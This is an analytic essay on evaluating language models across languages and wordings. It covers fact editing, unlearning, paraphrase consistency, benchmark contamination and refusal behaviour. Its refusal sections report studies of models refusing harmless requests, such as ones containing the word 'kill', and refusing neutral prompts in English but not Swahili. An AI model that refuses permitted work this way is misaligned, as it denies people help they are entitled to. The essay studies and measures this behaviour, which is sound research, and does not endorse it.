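Related knowledge also seems to make a fact more stable. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. After they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. A model might go along with the other agents while still representing the fact, so this drop alone is weak evidence about its knowledge. Better evidence comes from a larger set of tests, in which accuracy fell less for facts whose neighbours the model also knew well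 (17.6%) than for relatively isolated ones (28.8%).

Editing a fact in one language only sometimes changes it in others. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that edits in one language can spread to unedited languages. *CLM-Bench* (2026) found that editing the same fact in two languages requires changes in almost unrelated directions, and argues that this is why edits fail to carry over. According to *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), an edit may have little effect on the representation in another language, or may move it in a different direction than an edit made in that language would. Aligning the languages' representations helped edits spread but did not consistently make them succeed.

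This doesn't prove that models store each fact separately in each language, because the edit itself may add an English exception on top of a shared fact. The edited model would then answer "Norway" in English and still answer "Japan" in Russian, even though both languages had used the same stored fact before the edit. Directions that look unrelated don't prove separate storage either, since Opiełka and colleagues found that vectors with almost no similarity could still help to produce the same answer. A successful edit is easier to interpret. If an English edit changes the Russian answer and the model still gives Japan as the Shiba Inu's country, the edit must have changed something that both languages use.

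### Deleting a fact

*Unlearning* trains a model to stop giving certain information, such as private or dangerous details. Forgetting also spreads unevenly between languages. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) reports tests in which researchers taught a model material in several languages, then tried to remove it using only English. With one method, the model's retention score fell to 0.87 in English but stayed between 0.98 and 1 in Chinese, German, Korean and Russian. Because the model forgot so little even in English, this result is a weak test of whether forgetting spreads. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found partial transfer between similar languages, such as English and French, and concluded that unlearning in one language doesn't guarantee forgetting in others.

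*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) is more optimistic about partial transfer, arguing that if a model forgets anything in languages the researchers did not target, it must store facts in a region that languages share. But a model that has become worse at answering questions in general would show the same pattern. So might a model that has learned to avoid a person's name, if the name is spelled the same in both languages. The natural control is to test whether the model still knows neighbouring facts. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) points out that earlier studies did not check whether the model keeps comparable knowledge, and introduces a benchmark that does. The benchmark also covers cases where the model should forget something in only some languages.

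A model may still store a fact after unlearning, even if the forgetting spreads across languages and spares neighbouring facts. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations before and after unlearning and found that the main changes were in the later layers, while the early and middle layers stayed well aligned across languages. Steering against the change restored much of the lost knowledge in several languages, without retraining the model on it. The effect that spread between languages was therefore largely a signal that suppressed the answer. A model can share such a signal across languages whether it stores the fact once or separately in each, so the spread of forgetting is weaker evidence for a shared fact than the spread of an edit to a specific new answer.

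## Capability tests in new wordings, languages and formats

Skills are harder to test than single facts. A skill such as arithmetic should extend to any number of questions, but researchers usually test it with one fixed, published set, which may end up in a model's training text. Suppose one question reads, "A kennel has 12 dogs, and each eats 3 tins of food a day. How many tins does the kennel need for a week?" A model might work out the answer, 252, or recall it from a website that reprinted the test. Rewording the question, translating it or turning it into multiple choice should make little difference to a model that can multiply, but could cause one that has only memorised the original to answer incorrectly.

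This kind of test seemed to expose some memorisation in small models. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, gave each of two 7-billion-parameter models about 600 school science questions, first in the published wording and then in paraphrases written by the other model. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points, for example from 84% to 74% for Mistral 7B on the easier questions. Formatting alone could change a model's accuracy even more, by tens of percentage points, according to a 2024 result cited in *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026).

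### What a drop can mean

Memorised wording is only one reason why a score might fall, and each of the others leaves its own traces.

| Why the score fell | What else one would expect |
|---|---|
| The model had memorised the original wording | It does no better on newly written questions than on the reworded ones |
| The new version is harder, or faulty | Other models fail the same versions, and people may too |
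| The model has a weak command of the language | It also does badly on new questions in that language |
| Chance | Its answers vary as much when it gets the original wording again |

Faulty paraphrases could explain part of what Navarro Carranza found. The study used one paraphrase per question, and manual inspection showed that some added or dropped information. Even the much stronger model that Karne used changed the meaning in nearly 4% of its English paraphrases, and that error rate alone could lower a tested model's score by about 3 points.

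Chance is less of a concern for a total score. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) gave three models the same test five times each, and the standard deviation of each model's accuracy was at most 0.6 points. But a total can stay steady even when many individual answers change between runs, because the changes can cancel out. These changes matter a great deal when a test requires a model to be right every time.

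### The arithmetic of consistency

If a model is right with probability *p* on each of *k* independent tries, it is right on all of them with probability *p*ᵏ. A model that is right 97% of the time therefore gets five out of five only 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). This 11-point drop would occur even if all five tries used the same wording, so someone who tested five different wordings could wrongly blame the wordings for it.

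The remedy is to compare how much a model's answers vary between repeats of one wording with how much they vary between wordings. For example, two models could each answer a question correctly 80% of the time, one because it is right on 80% of tries whatever the wording, and the other because it is always right on 80% of wordings and always wrong on the rest.

| | Two repeats of one wording disagree | Two different wordings disagree | Five repeats of one wording all right | Five different wordings all right |
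|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 32% | 32% | 33% | 33% |
| Model B | 0% | 32% | 80% | 33% |

Only model B depends on the wording, but the columns for different wordings are identical, so a researcher who never repeats a prompt cannot tell these models apart.

The comparison also gives a measure of how much the wording matters. Let *p* now be the chance of a right answer to one particular wording, and let μ be its average over many wordings. Two repeats disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two randomly chosen wordings disagree with probability 2μ(1 − μ). Averaging the first over all wordings and subtracting it from the second leaves

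2μ(1 − μ) − E[2*p*(1 − *p*)] = 2 Var(*p*),

so the gap between the two rates of disagreement is twice the variance of *p*. For model A the gap is zero.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with four models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3 8B. Each model answered questions from three benchmarks in seven wordings, five times per wording. Answers disagreed more often between wordings than between repeats in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was a Llama model that got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for disagreement. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3 8B's answers disagreed 6.6% of the time between repeats and 17.2% of the time between wordings. The formula gives a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points between wordings in its chance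 of a right answer. Faulty paraphrases probably don't explain this effect, because human annotators agreed with the study's automatic check of meaning on 97–98% of the pairs they read.

Switching off a model's random choice of words doesn't entirely remove the need for repeats, though many researchers assume it does. Faghih and colleagues found that with the randomness off, answers to the same wording still differed in correctness in 0.2–4.9% of cases, because of small irregularities in the software that runs the models. Answers to different wordings differed in correctness in up to 16.4% of cases.

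Tests that reword each request also show that two models with the same average can have quite different skills. On a test of calling software tools, GPT-5.4 Mini and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B had nearly the same average score. GPT-5.4 Mini was 9.6 points ahead when a model had to succeed on all five wordings of a request, but 6.8 points behind when one success in five was enough. The Qwen model could do more of the tasks, but often only with some of the wordings.

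### Reading a fall from 95% to 38%

Thakur and colleagues reworded problems from three benchmarks in about 20 ways each and gave them to eight open models. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-20B answered 94.8% of the problems correctly in the original wording, but only 38.0% correctly in every wording. By the same arithmetic, twenty independent tries at 94.8% each would all succeed about 34% of the time. This comparison is rough because the number of rewordings varied between problems, but a fall of this size could occur even if the average rewording were no harder than the original.

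Thakur and colleagues had each model answer each wording once, with randomness off, so they have no repeats to compare. The closest substitute is a change that only adds white space, which made 11.7% of the previously correct answers wrong. Recasting a problem as a series of smaller questions made 48.9% of them wrong. The gap between these figures is much better evidence that wording matters than the fall to 38% is.

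It is less clear that memorisation is why performance fell. The same kinds of rewording tended to hurt performance most across the eight models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. This would be expected if some rewordings made the problems harder or introduced errors, and no human checked the rewordings. In one example, Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information to solve a reworded problem about the thickness of four books, which would be correct if the rewording had left out the measurements.

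The study also concludes that the best models' scores depend most on wording, since these models lose many more right answers than they gain. But almost any disturbance would produce this pattern in a model that starts at 94.8%, because it can gain at most 5.2 points and lose up to 94.8.

### Humanity's First Exam

Current models also score lower when they have to be consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistent. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get five tries in a row right 86% of the time, but the exam requires sixteen tries.

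The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three variants, and every model answered every question six times. From the six answers, Kelly and colleagues estimate the chance that four tries would all be right. If *c* of the six are right, this is the number of ways to choose four right answers divided by the number of ways to choose any four:

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4).

One mistake in six cuts the score for that question to 5/15, or a third. The score for the family is the product of the scores of its four questions. The paper reports the score for repeats separately, so readers can see where the best five models lose points.

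| What the model has to get right | Expected if all tries were independent | Average of the best five |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 97% | 97% |
| Four tries at one question | 88% | 96% |
| Four tries at each of four related questions | 60% | 86% |

Asking the same question repeatedly lowers these models' scores very little. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, fell only from 97.8% to 97.5% when it had to answer a question correctly four times. Most of the loss comes from having to answer every question in a family correctly, because failures on the different questions are almost independent. If they were fully independent, multiplying the scores for single questions would give an average of 83%, not far below the actual 86%.

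The variants are different questions rather than paraphrases, so this result may not mean that the model depends on the wording, as model B does. In one family, the original question shows a picture of some words and asks for the colour of the second letter of each. The variants show other pictures and ask about the third letter, the vowels or the second consonant. Each has a different answer, so a model cannot pass by memorising one of them, which is an advantage over a paraphrase test. However, a failure may mean only that one picture was harder to make out. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to mistakes of visual perception.

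Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed tries, while the other three questions together accounted for 11. A quirk in how one model reads a phrase would not produce this pattern. The exam separates repeats from variants, but it doesn't separate the effect of a variant's wording from the effect of its difficulty. That would require paraphrasing each variant without changing its picture or answer.

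Good variants are hard to write, even for a careful team. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of the 251 families that had passed their test with human volunteers, for faults such as ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers. They had also chosen questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so the scores are a poor measure of how often models fail on everyday requests. Some failures are also unrelated to skill, as when Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, which lowered its consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

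The human results suggest that inconsistent answers don't by themselves show that a concept is missing. Volunteers got about 91% of the original questions right on one try, and a reviewer attributed every mistake to the person rather than the question. Nobody tested the volunteers on the variants, but if they were equally accurate on those and their mistakes were independent, they would get all four questions in a family right only about two-thirds of the time. We wouldn't conclude from this that they have no concept of colour or number.

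Memorised wording does show up in one group of errors, about 8% of the wrong answers, where the model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook answer to a famous riddle after the examiners had changed a crucial detail. The model's answer stayed the same when the meaning changed. Paraphrasing the original riddle would not have exposed this, because the textbook answer would still have been right.

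### Formats and the order of options

Changes of format barely affect several recent models, at least on simple choices. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered four models either a 50% chance of 20 tokens (points in a game) or a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15. They looked for the guaranteed amount at which each model switched away from the gamble. Then they repeated the prompt, reworded it in 37 ways, swapped the options, presented the choices together or one at a time, and changed the form of the reply. The table shows how far the switching point moved, in tokens.

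| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard deviation) | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Wording (range of the most similar 80%) | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Order of the options | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choices together or one at a time | 1.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Form of the reply | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four, since higher figures mean more variation, although the paper's text at one point calls it the most stable. Its figure for wording may overstate the effect of wording. A range over dozens of versions will exceed a standard deviation even if wording has no effect, and variation between repeats, with a standard deviation of 0.31, could by itself spread the middle 80% of results over about 0.8 tokens. The effects of order and presentation are more convincing because each comes from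 comparing only two versions, and they are about three and nearly five times the standard deviation, respectively.

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 and found that sensitivity to format mostly shrank with each generation. Older results on formatting are therefore a poor guide to current models. But a choice between gambles has no right answer, and a model could make the same choices in every format and still score lower on a mathematics test when its format changes.

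### When memory crosses languages

Translation changes a question more thoroughly than a paraphrase does, but the score then also depends on how well the model knows the language. *Parallel* benchmarks, which ask the same questions in several languages, are more informative if they include unpublished questions. Suppose a model scores 90% on a published test in English and 75% on its Swahili translation. If it gets the same two scores on new questions of the same difficulty, its Swahili is weak. If it instead scores 76% in English and 75% in Swahili on the new questions, its Swahili is fine, and about 14 points of its score on the published English test probably came from memory.

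A model that does equally well in both languages may still be relying on memory, as Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*. *Contamination* means that a model's training text included the test questions. They translated three multiple-choice tests into seven languages and trained copies of Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B on the translated questions and answers 36 times over. They trained each copy on one test in one language, then gave it the original test in English. The table shows some of the results for Llama.

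| Language of the leaked test | MMLU (many subjects) | ARC-Challenge (science) | MathQA (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 63.8% | 60.8% | 42.0% |
| Spanish | 80.6% | 73.3% | 94.0% |
| German | 65.3% | 61.2% | 88.2% |
| Korean | 68.1% | 46.2% | 81.7% |
| English | 98.0% | 91.6% | 97.8% |

The English score rose in 35 of the 42 combinations of model, test and language. All seven falls were on ARC-Challenge, and Yao and colleagues attribute them to poor translations. European languages generally raised scores more than Asian ones. The very large gains in mathematics may be because most of the options in MathQA are numbers. A model that has learned to pick "252" after a Spanish question about a kennel can pick the same digits when the question is in English.

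These models would do well in both English and Spanish, so a researcher who saw only the scores might credit them with a skill that doesn't depend on language. Methods that look for memorised English text mostly failed to detect the leak, because the models had never trained on that text.

Yao and colleagues propose a cleverer check, called *choice confusion*, which replaces the wrong options for each question with right answers to other questions. The kennel question might offer 252, photosynthesis, the French Revolution and Mount Everest. This is very easy for anyone who understands the question, but a model that has only memorised right answers has memorised all four options. The Llama model without a leak improved from 63.8% on the original MMLU to 90.1% on the easier version. The one trained on the French translation fell from 79.2% to 36.5%.

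The copy of Llama trained on the German version of ARC-Challenge improved slightly more than the clean model, so the check missed it. This matters little, since the leak had raised the copy's score on the original benchmark by less than half a point. False alarms are a bigger concern. When Yao and colleagues applied the check to published models, they flagged Phi-2 as possibly contaminated on MMLU because it improved by only 1.2 points. But Phi-2 had scored 23.8% on the original, about what guessing would give with four options. A model that had memorised the answers should have done far better, so Phi-2 more likely had trouble with the format.

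Contamination can make a model more consistent across languages. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small models on Arabic translations of MMLU questions. English accuracy rose in all four, for instance from 57.7% to 69.0% in Mistral 7B, though some of the gain may have come from the contaminated models having more training in total. Before contamination, each model chose the same answer in English, Arabic and French on 9% to 27% of questions. Afterwards, agreement peaked at between 31% and 85%.

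The 85% agreement came from a Gemma model that got only 28% of the English questions right. Most of its matching answers must have been wrong, perhaps because it favoured one letter. Abbas and colleagues treat unusually high agreement as a possible sign of contamination, not proof, since a model's answers can match for other reasons, including that it has the relevant knowledge. Researchers who report agreement across languages should at least count right and wrong answers separately.

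### From a stable score to a skill

A score that stays high on new questions, in several wordings and formats, is good evidence about a model's behaviour. The model will probably get the next question of that kind right, however a user phrases it. That may be all someone needs to know when choosing a model for school arithmetic. The evidence is strongest when the questions are new in every language and the right answers change between variants, because memorised answers then help little.

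Consistency across wordings is much weaker evidence about how the model represents the question. Mikaelson and colleagues argue that the steady models in the risk study are consistent because they apply a single rule, which is to take the option with the higher average payoff. Some keep applying it when a scenario adds legal constraints or changes what is at stake. These models make the same choices after rewording because most of the words don't affect those choices.

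In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave the same answer to two paraphrases of a question about values about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models did so every time, though the people presumably understood the questions at least as well. Opiełka and colleagues found that a model may use different components to reach the same answer in different formats.

Even a crude program could pass a demanding test of this kind. It could pick out the numbers in the kennel question, count a week as seven, and multiply. It would answer 252 in any wording and any language whose numerals it can read, and if the kennel got another dog, it would correctly answer 273. But if the kennel had 12 dogs, of which 3 were puppies, and each dog ate one tin a day, the program would still answer 252, although the kennel would need only 84 tins. A model that answers 84 is not using that program,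 but it may be using a better shortcut, and we may never be able to tell from its answers alone.

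## Refusals across languages and phrasings

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a refusal can depend on a shortcut as crude as multiplying every number in the kennel question. If a model refuses to help someone poison a neighbour's dog, it may be responding to the word "poison", to poisoning as a topic, or to a judgement that the answer would cause harm. A second refusal in Russian wouldn't show which, because a translation normally keeps the alarming word, the topic and the harm.

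Harmless requests are more informative. In the table, killing a Python process means stopping a program written in the Python programming language.

| Request | If the model responds to alarming words | If it responds to the topic | If it judges harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with poisoning a neighbour's dog | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| "Which poisons did Agatha Christie use in her novels?" | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
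| "How do I kill a Python process?" | Refuses | Answers | Answers |

A test of refusals should include both harmful and harmless requests. The model should refuse a harmful request in any wording or language, and answer a harmless one even if it contains alarming words. A model that refuses everything is perfectly invariant and meets the first requirement, while one that refuses nothing meets the second. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) subtracts the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones. Both of these models then score zero, while a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones scores 85 points.

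Translating a harmless question can remove the alarming word that made it a useful test. German programmers usually "end" a process ("beenden") rather than "kill" it, so a German version of the Python question may contain no alarming word. A model that refuses the English question and answers the German one could be reacting to words in both languages, but its lower refusal rate in German would make its judgement look better there.

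### Tests of unnecessary refusal

Röttger and colleagues published an early test of this kind, XSTest, in 2024. It contains ten types of safe prompts that sound unsafe. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends the list to twelve types, in a set of 580 safe and unsafe prompts, and marks the words in each prompt that might trigger a refusal. It also counts partial refusals separately, since a model may answer part of a question and decline the rest.

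XSTest and a later test, OR-Bench, found that models differ widely in how often they refuse safe requests. According to *PowerBench* (2026), both tests also found that models which refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more safe ones. One would expect this if the models ranked requests by a rough measure of danger and differed mainly in their threshold for refusing. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, whereas telling harmful requests from safe ones more accurately reduces both.

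Recent models refuse far fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The harmless requests cover the same 16 policy areas as the harmful ones, so they test a model's reaction to sensitive topics more than its reaction to particular words. Anthropic ran each model with no added instructions, and again on its consumer website with that site's standing instructions.

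| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, without instructions | With instructions | Harmless requests refused, without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The instructions made all three models safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests, so part of their effect is to lower the threshold for refusing. On these figures the benefit outweighs the harm, since Fable 5.1 gained almost 5 points on harmful requests and lost a third of a point on harmless ones.

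The card combines the results for the seven languages, so its overall rate of 94.67% could conceal a large gap between them. If every language had the same number of prompts and six of them were at 99%, the seventh would be at about 69%. Such an extreme gap seems unlikely, because *Section 8*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between the same seven languages on harmful requests. The overall rate of 0% for unnecessary refusals means that there were none in any language.

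Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October, distinguishes forbidden coding requests from permitted ones better than Haiku 4.5 does. Anthropic (2026) gave it 61 coding requests that break the company's rules and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses, and ran each ten times. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the forbidden requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, up from 88.7%. Simply refusing more or less often could not have improved both figures. On 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections, Haiku 5.5 handled every harmful request safely and refused one legitimate request (0.33%).

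Users may still meet more refusals than these figures suggest, because the system card's tests leave out Anthropic's separate filters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic chose to block by topic in those fields, knowing that this would also block some harmless questions about viruses.

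### Refusals that differ by language

*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini neutral prompts in English and Swahili about demographic groups. Gemini refused none. GPT-5.2 refused 169 in English and none in Swahili, and about three-fifths of its refusals concerned race or ethnicity. The paper concludes that GPT-5.2 was matching English surface patterns rather than detecting a sensitive concept.

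Refusals clearly differ between the two languages, but the evidence doesn't fully support the paper's explanation. GPT-5.2 refused only 17.8% of the prompts containing "Black person", so the phrase alone can't have been enough to trigger a refusal. The model might also have classed the prompts as sensitive in both languages and acted on this only in English. If English paraphrases without the suspected trigger phrases ended the refusals, the paper's explanation would be much more plausible.

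The effect of language on refusals also varies by model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measured how often open models refuse harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. Olmo refused 47.9% of them in Czech and 6.5% in Amharic, while a Llama model refused 11.3% in Czech and 25.0% in Amharic. *PowerBench* describes a similar result for five models translating criminal-law rulings into four European languages. Two of them refused often, at rates that varied by language, and the researchers attributed this to how developers had trained each model.

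### Whether safety training carries over

If a model represents harm in the same way in every language, safety training in English should also change its behaviour in other languages. The most encouraging evidence concerns toxic text, such as insults and threats. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models on 24,576 English prompts to prefer a non-toxic continuation over a toxic one. They then tested the models on provocative prompts in 17 languages, generating 25 continuations of each prompt.

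For mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. Li and colleagues adjusted under 2% of the larger models' parameters, which they suspect is why those models improved less.

They also looked for the cause inside mGPT. Using English prompts, they found 36 neurons that contribute to toxic output, and the same neurons were active on toxic prompts in many of the other languages. Training made these neurons less active across the languages. When the researchers reduced these neurons' activity without training the model, average toxicity fell from 0.175 to 0.032, so the model uses them in more than one language.

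The training carried over better to some languages than to others. Li and colleagues measured how closely mGPT aligns each language with English by taking 200 prompts in both languages and checking how often they could match a prompt to its English counterpart using its activations. This measure correlated at 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity, and so accounts for about half of the variation between languages. But alignment may not be the cause, because the languages that improved least (Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech) also have the least text in mGPT's training data. Researchers could test this by improving one language's alignment without adding much text in it, then repeating the English training.

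Toxicity is also an easier case than refusal, because a model can write less toxic text by avoiding certain words. Several of the 36 neurons promote lists of sexual or political terms in various languages. Refusing a politely worded harmful request requires inferring what the answer would be used for. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 12 European languages, finds that safety training does not carry over reliably from English. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model kept strong safety behaviour across the languages, while smaller models did worse, especially in languages with little training text.

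Training in many languages at once seems to carry over well to other languages, at least on the harmless half of the test prompts. *How I Aligned Your Model* compares unnecessary refusals before and after such training, including in 16 languages not used in the training.

| Language | In the training? | Apertus, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | Yes | 13.2% → 0.0% | 17.8% → 0.0% |
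| Bosnian | No | 12.4% → 0.0% | 17.8% → 0.0% |
| Armenian | No | 16.7% → 0.0% | 4.7% → 0.0% |
| Basque | No | 22.1% → 0.0% | 22.0% → 4.9% |

Bosnian is a weak test because it is so close to Croatian that a model could treat the two as one language. Basque has no known relatives and Armenian has its own alphabet, so the improvement in those languages is much better evidence of something shared across languages. The drops in refusals of harmless requests count as better discrimination only if the models still refuse similar harmful requests.

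*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) identifies the safety pathways inside a model that languages share, and trains those. The retrained models did not refuse noticeably more harmless requests, either on XSTest or on ordinary tasks in several languages. If the pathways merely produced refusals, training them would probably have made the models refuse more of these requests.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

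A model could recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it, or recognise that a request is harmless and still refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that judging harm and refusing are separate steps. Steering a model along one direction in its activations made it treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along another tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of whether the instruction was harmful. A model that unnecessarily refuses the Python question may therefore represent it as harmless but refuse anyway because training tied refusals to words like "kill".

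Later work mostly supports the separation. *HARC* (2026) finds that the two directions diverge at certain layers in five families of models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares the decision to refuse with a decision about whether something is morally wrong. The two decisions correspond to clearly different directions in OLMo and Llama, but the difference is less clear in Qwen. The paper warns that this doesn't prove that refusal ignores moral content, since a refusal could still draw on a small part of it.

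The distinction matters for translation because a model might share one step between languages and not the other. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a representation of refusal taken from one language also affects refusals in others, but that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly in some languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports a refusal direction closely aligned with English in Belarusian, but not in Bashkir or Tajik. Those two had a refusal-related signal that was strongest at different layers, so comparing languages at a single layer would understate what they have in common.

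Aziz and colleagues attribute more of the failure to the step from recognition to refusal. Three open models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text online and 43.9% in those with very little. Yet a measure of harmfulness built from the well-represented languages still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones in the others, with an AUC above 0.85 in most cases, although the level of the scores changed.

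For example, suppose that harmful requests in English score about 8, harmless ones score about 2, and the model refuses anything above 5. In another language, the scores might be 4 and −2. The gap is still about 6, but the model refuses nothing because no request reaches the threshold. Aziz and colleagues reset the threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, then used the result to correct the models' refusals. The difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests averaged 54.5 points with the correction and about 34 without it.

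This is good evidence that the models had usable information they were not acting on. It is less certain that the information is about harm. The harmless prompts in the dataset come from a general collection of everyday instructions, so they also differ from the harmful ones in topic and vocabulary. A detector for crime, or for violent words in many languages, might also reach an AUC of 0.85. Running the same measure on translations of the Agatha Christie and Python questions would show how much of the score reflects harm.

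### When Claude's values vary with the language

Most requests are neither harmful nor factual, and for these it is less obvious that a model should respond the same way in every language. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) examined 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, spread evenly over three models and 20 languages. A Claude model recorded which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each reply expressed, and the researchers condensed these into four scales based on which values tend to occur together.

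Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. It was most deferential in Arabic, most cautious in English, most willing to admit its errors in Dutch and, in Indonesian, most inclined to just get the task done. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, so the pattern does not arise only because Hindi speakers, for example, ask for comfort more often.

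But these conversations were not translations of one another, and the controls depend on accurate labels. The Decoder points out that the four scales capture about 15% of the variation left after the controls, and that Anthropic could not completely rule out language bias in the labelling. Hindi grammar, for instance, marks respect in its pronouns and verbs. If the labelling model counts this as warmth, Claude will seem warmer in Hindi even when it makes the same criticisms.

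In Anthropic's example, a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker show Claude the same business plan, and its replies may leave them with different ideas of how good the plan is. Suppose the business would run out of money in March under this plan. A gentler Hindi reply that mentions this is equivariant, since its manner changes with the language but its assessment does not. A Hindi reply that leaves it out is defective, however polite Hindi speakers expect advice to be. Researchers could check for such omissions by giving Claude translations of one plan and having bilingual readers list the problems each reply identifies.

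Sometimes the content should change too, because the language is evidence about the user's situation. Someone who asks in German which number to call for an ambulance probably needs 112. But the same question in Spanish could come from Spain, where the number is 112, or from Mexico, where it is 911, so the model should ask where the user is instead of assuming Spain. Responses to requests for help with poisoning a dog should vary much less, because the harm to the dog is the same whatever language the user writes in.

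Anthropic does not know how much of the variation is desirable. It suggests that uneven training data may be one cause, and that some differences may follow the conversational norms of each language. In *One Model, Many Personalities*, hilaryan (2026), a product manager who works on multilingual AI, argues that imposing English-style rigour on every language would itself be a bias, but that web text often misrepresents a culture's norms. She wants people who live in each market to decide which differences to keep.

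Knowing the cause would not settle the matter, because a tone that arose by accident from the training data might suit the people who speak the language, and a deliberately chosen one might not. Speakers of the same language also want different things. A Hindi speaker may want blunt criticism, and Claude's default tone in Hindi matters less if she can get it by asking. One could test this by requesting blunt feedback on the same plan in both languages. If the Hindi reply were still much softer about the plan's faults, it would be hard to argue that Claude was giving the user what she wanted.
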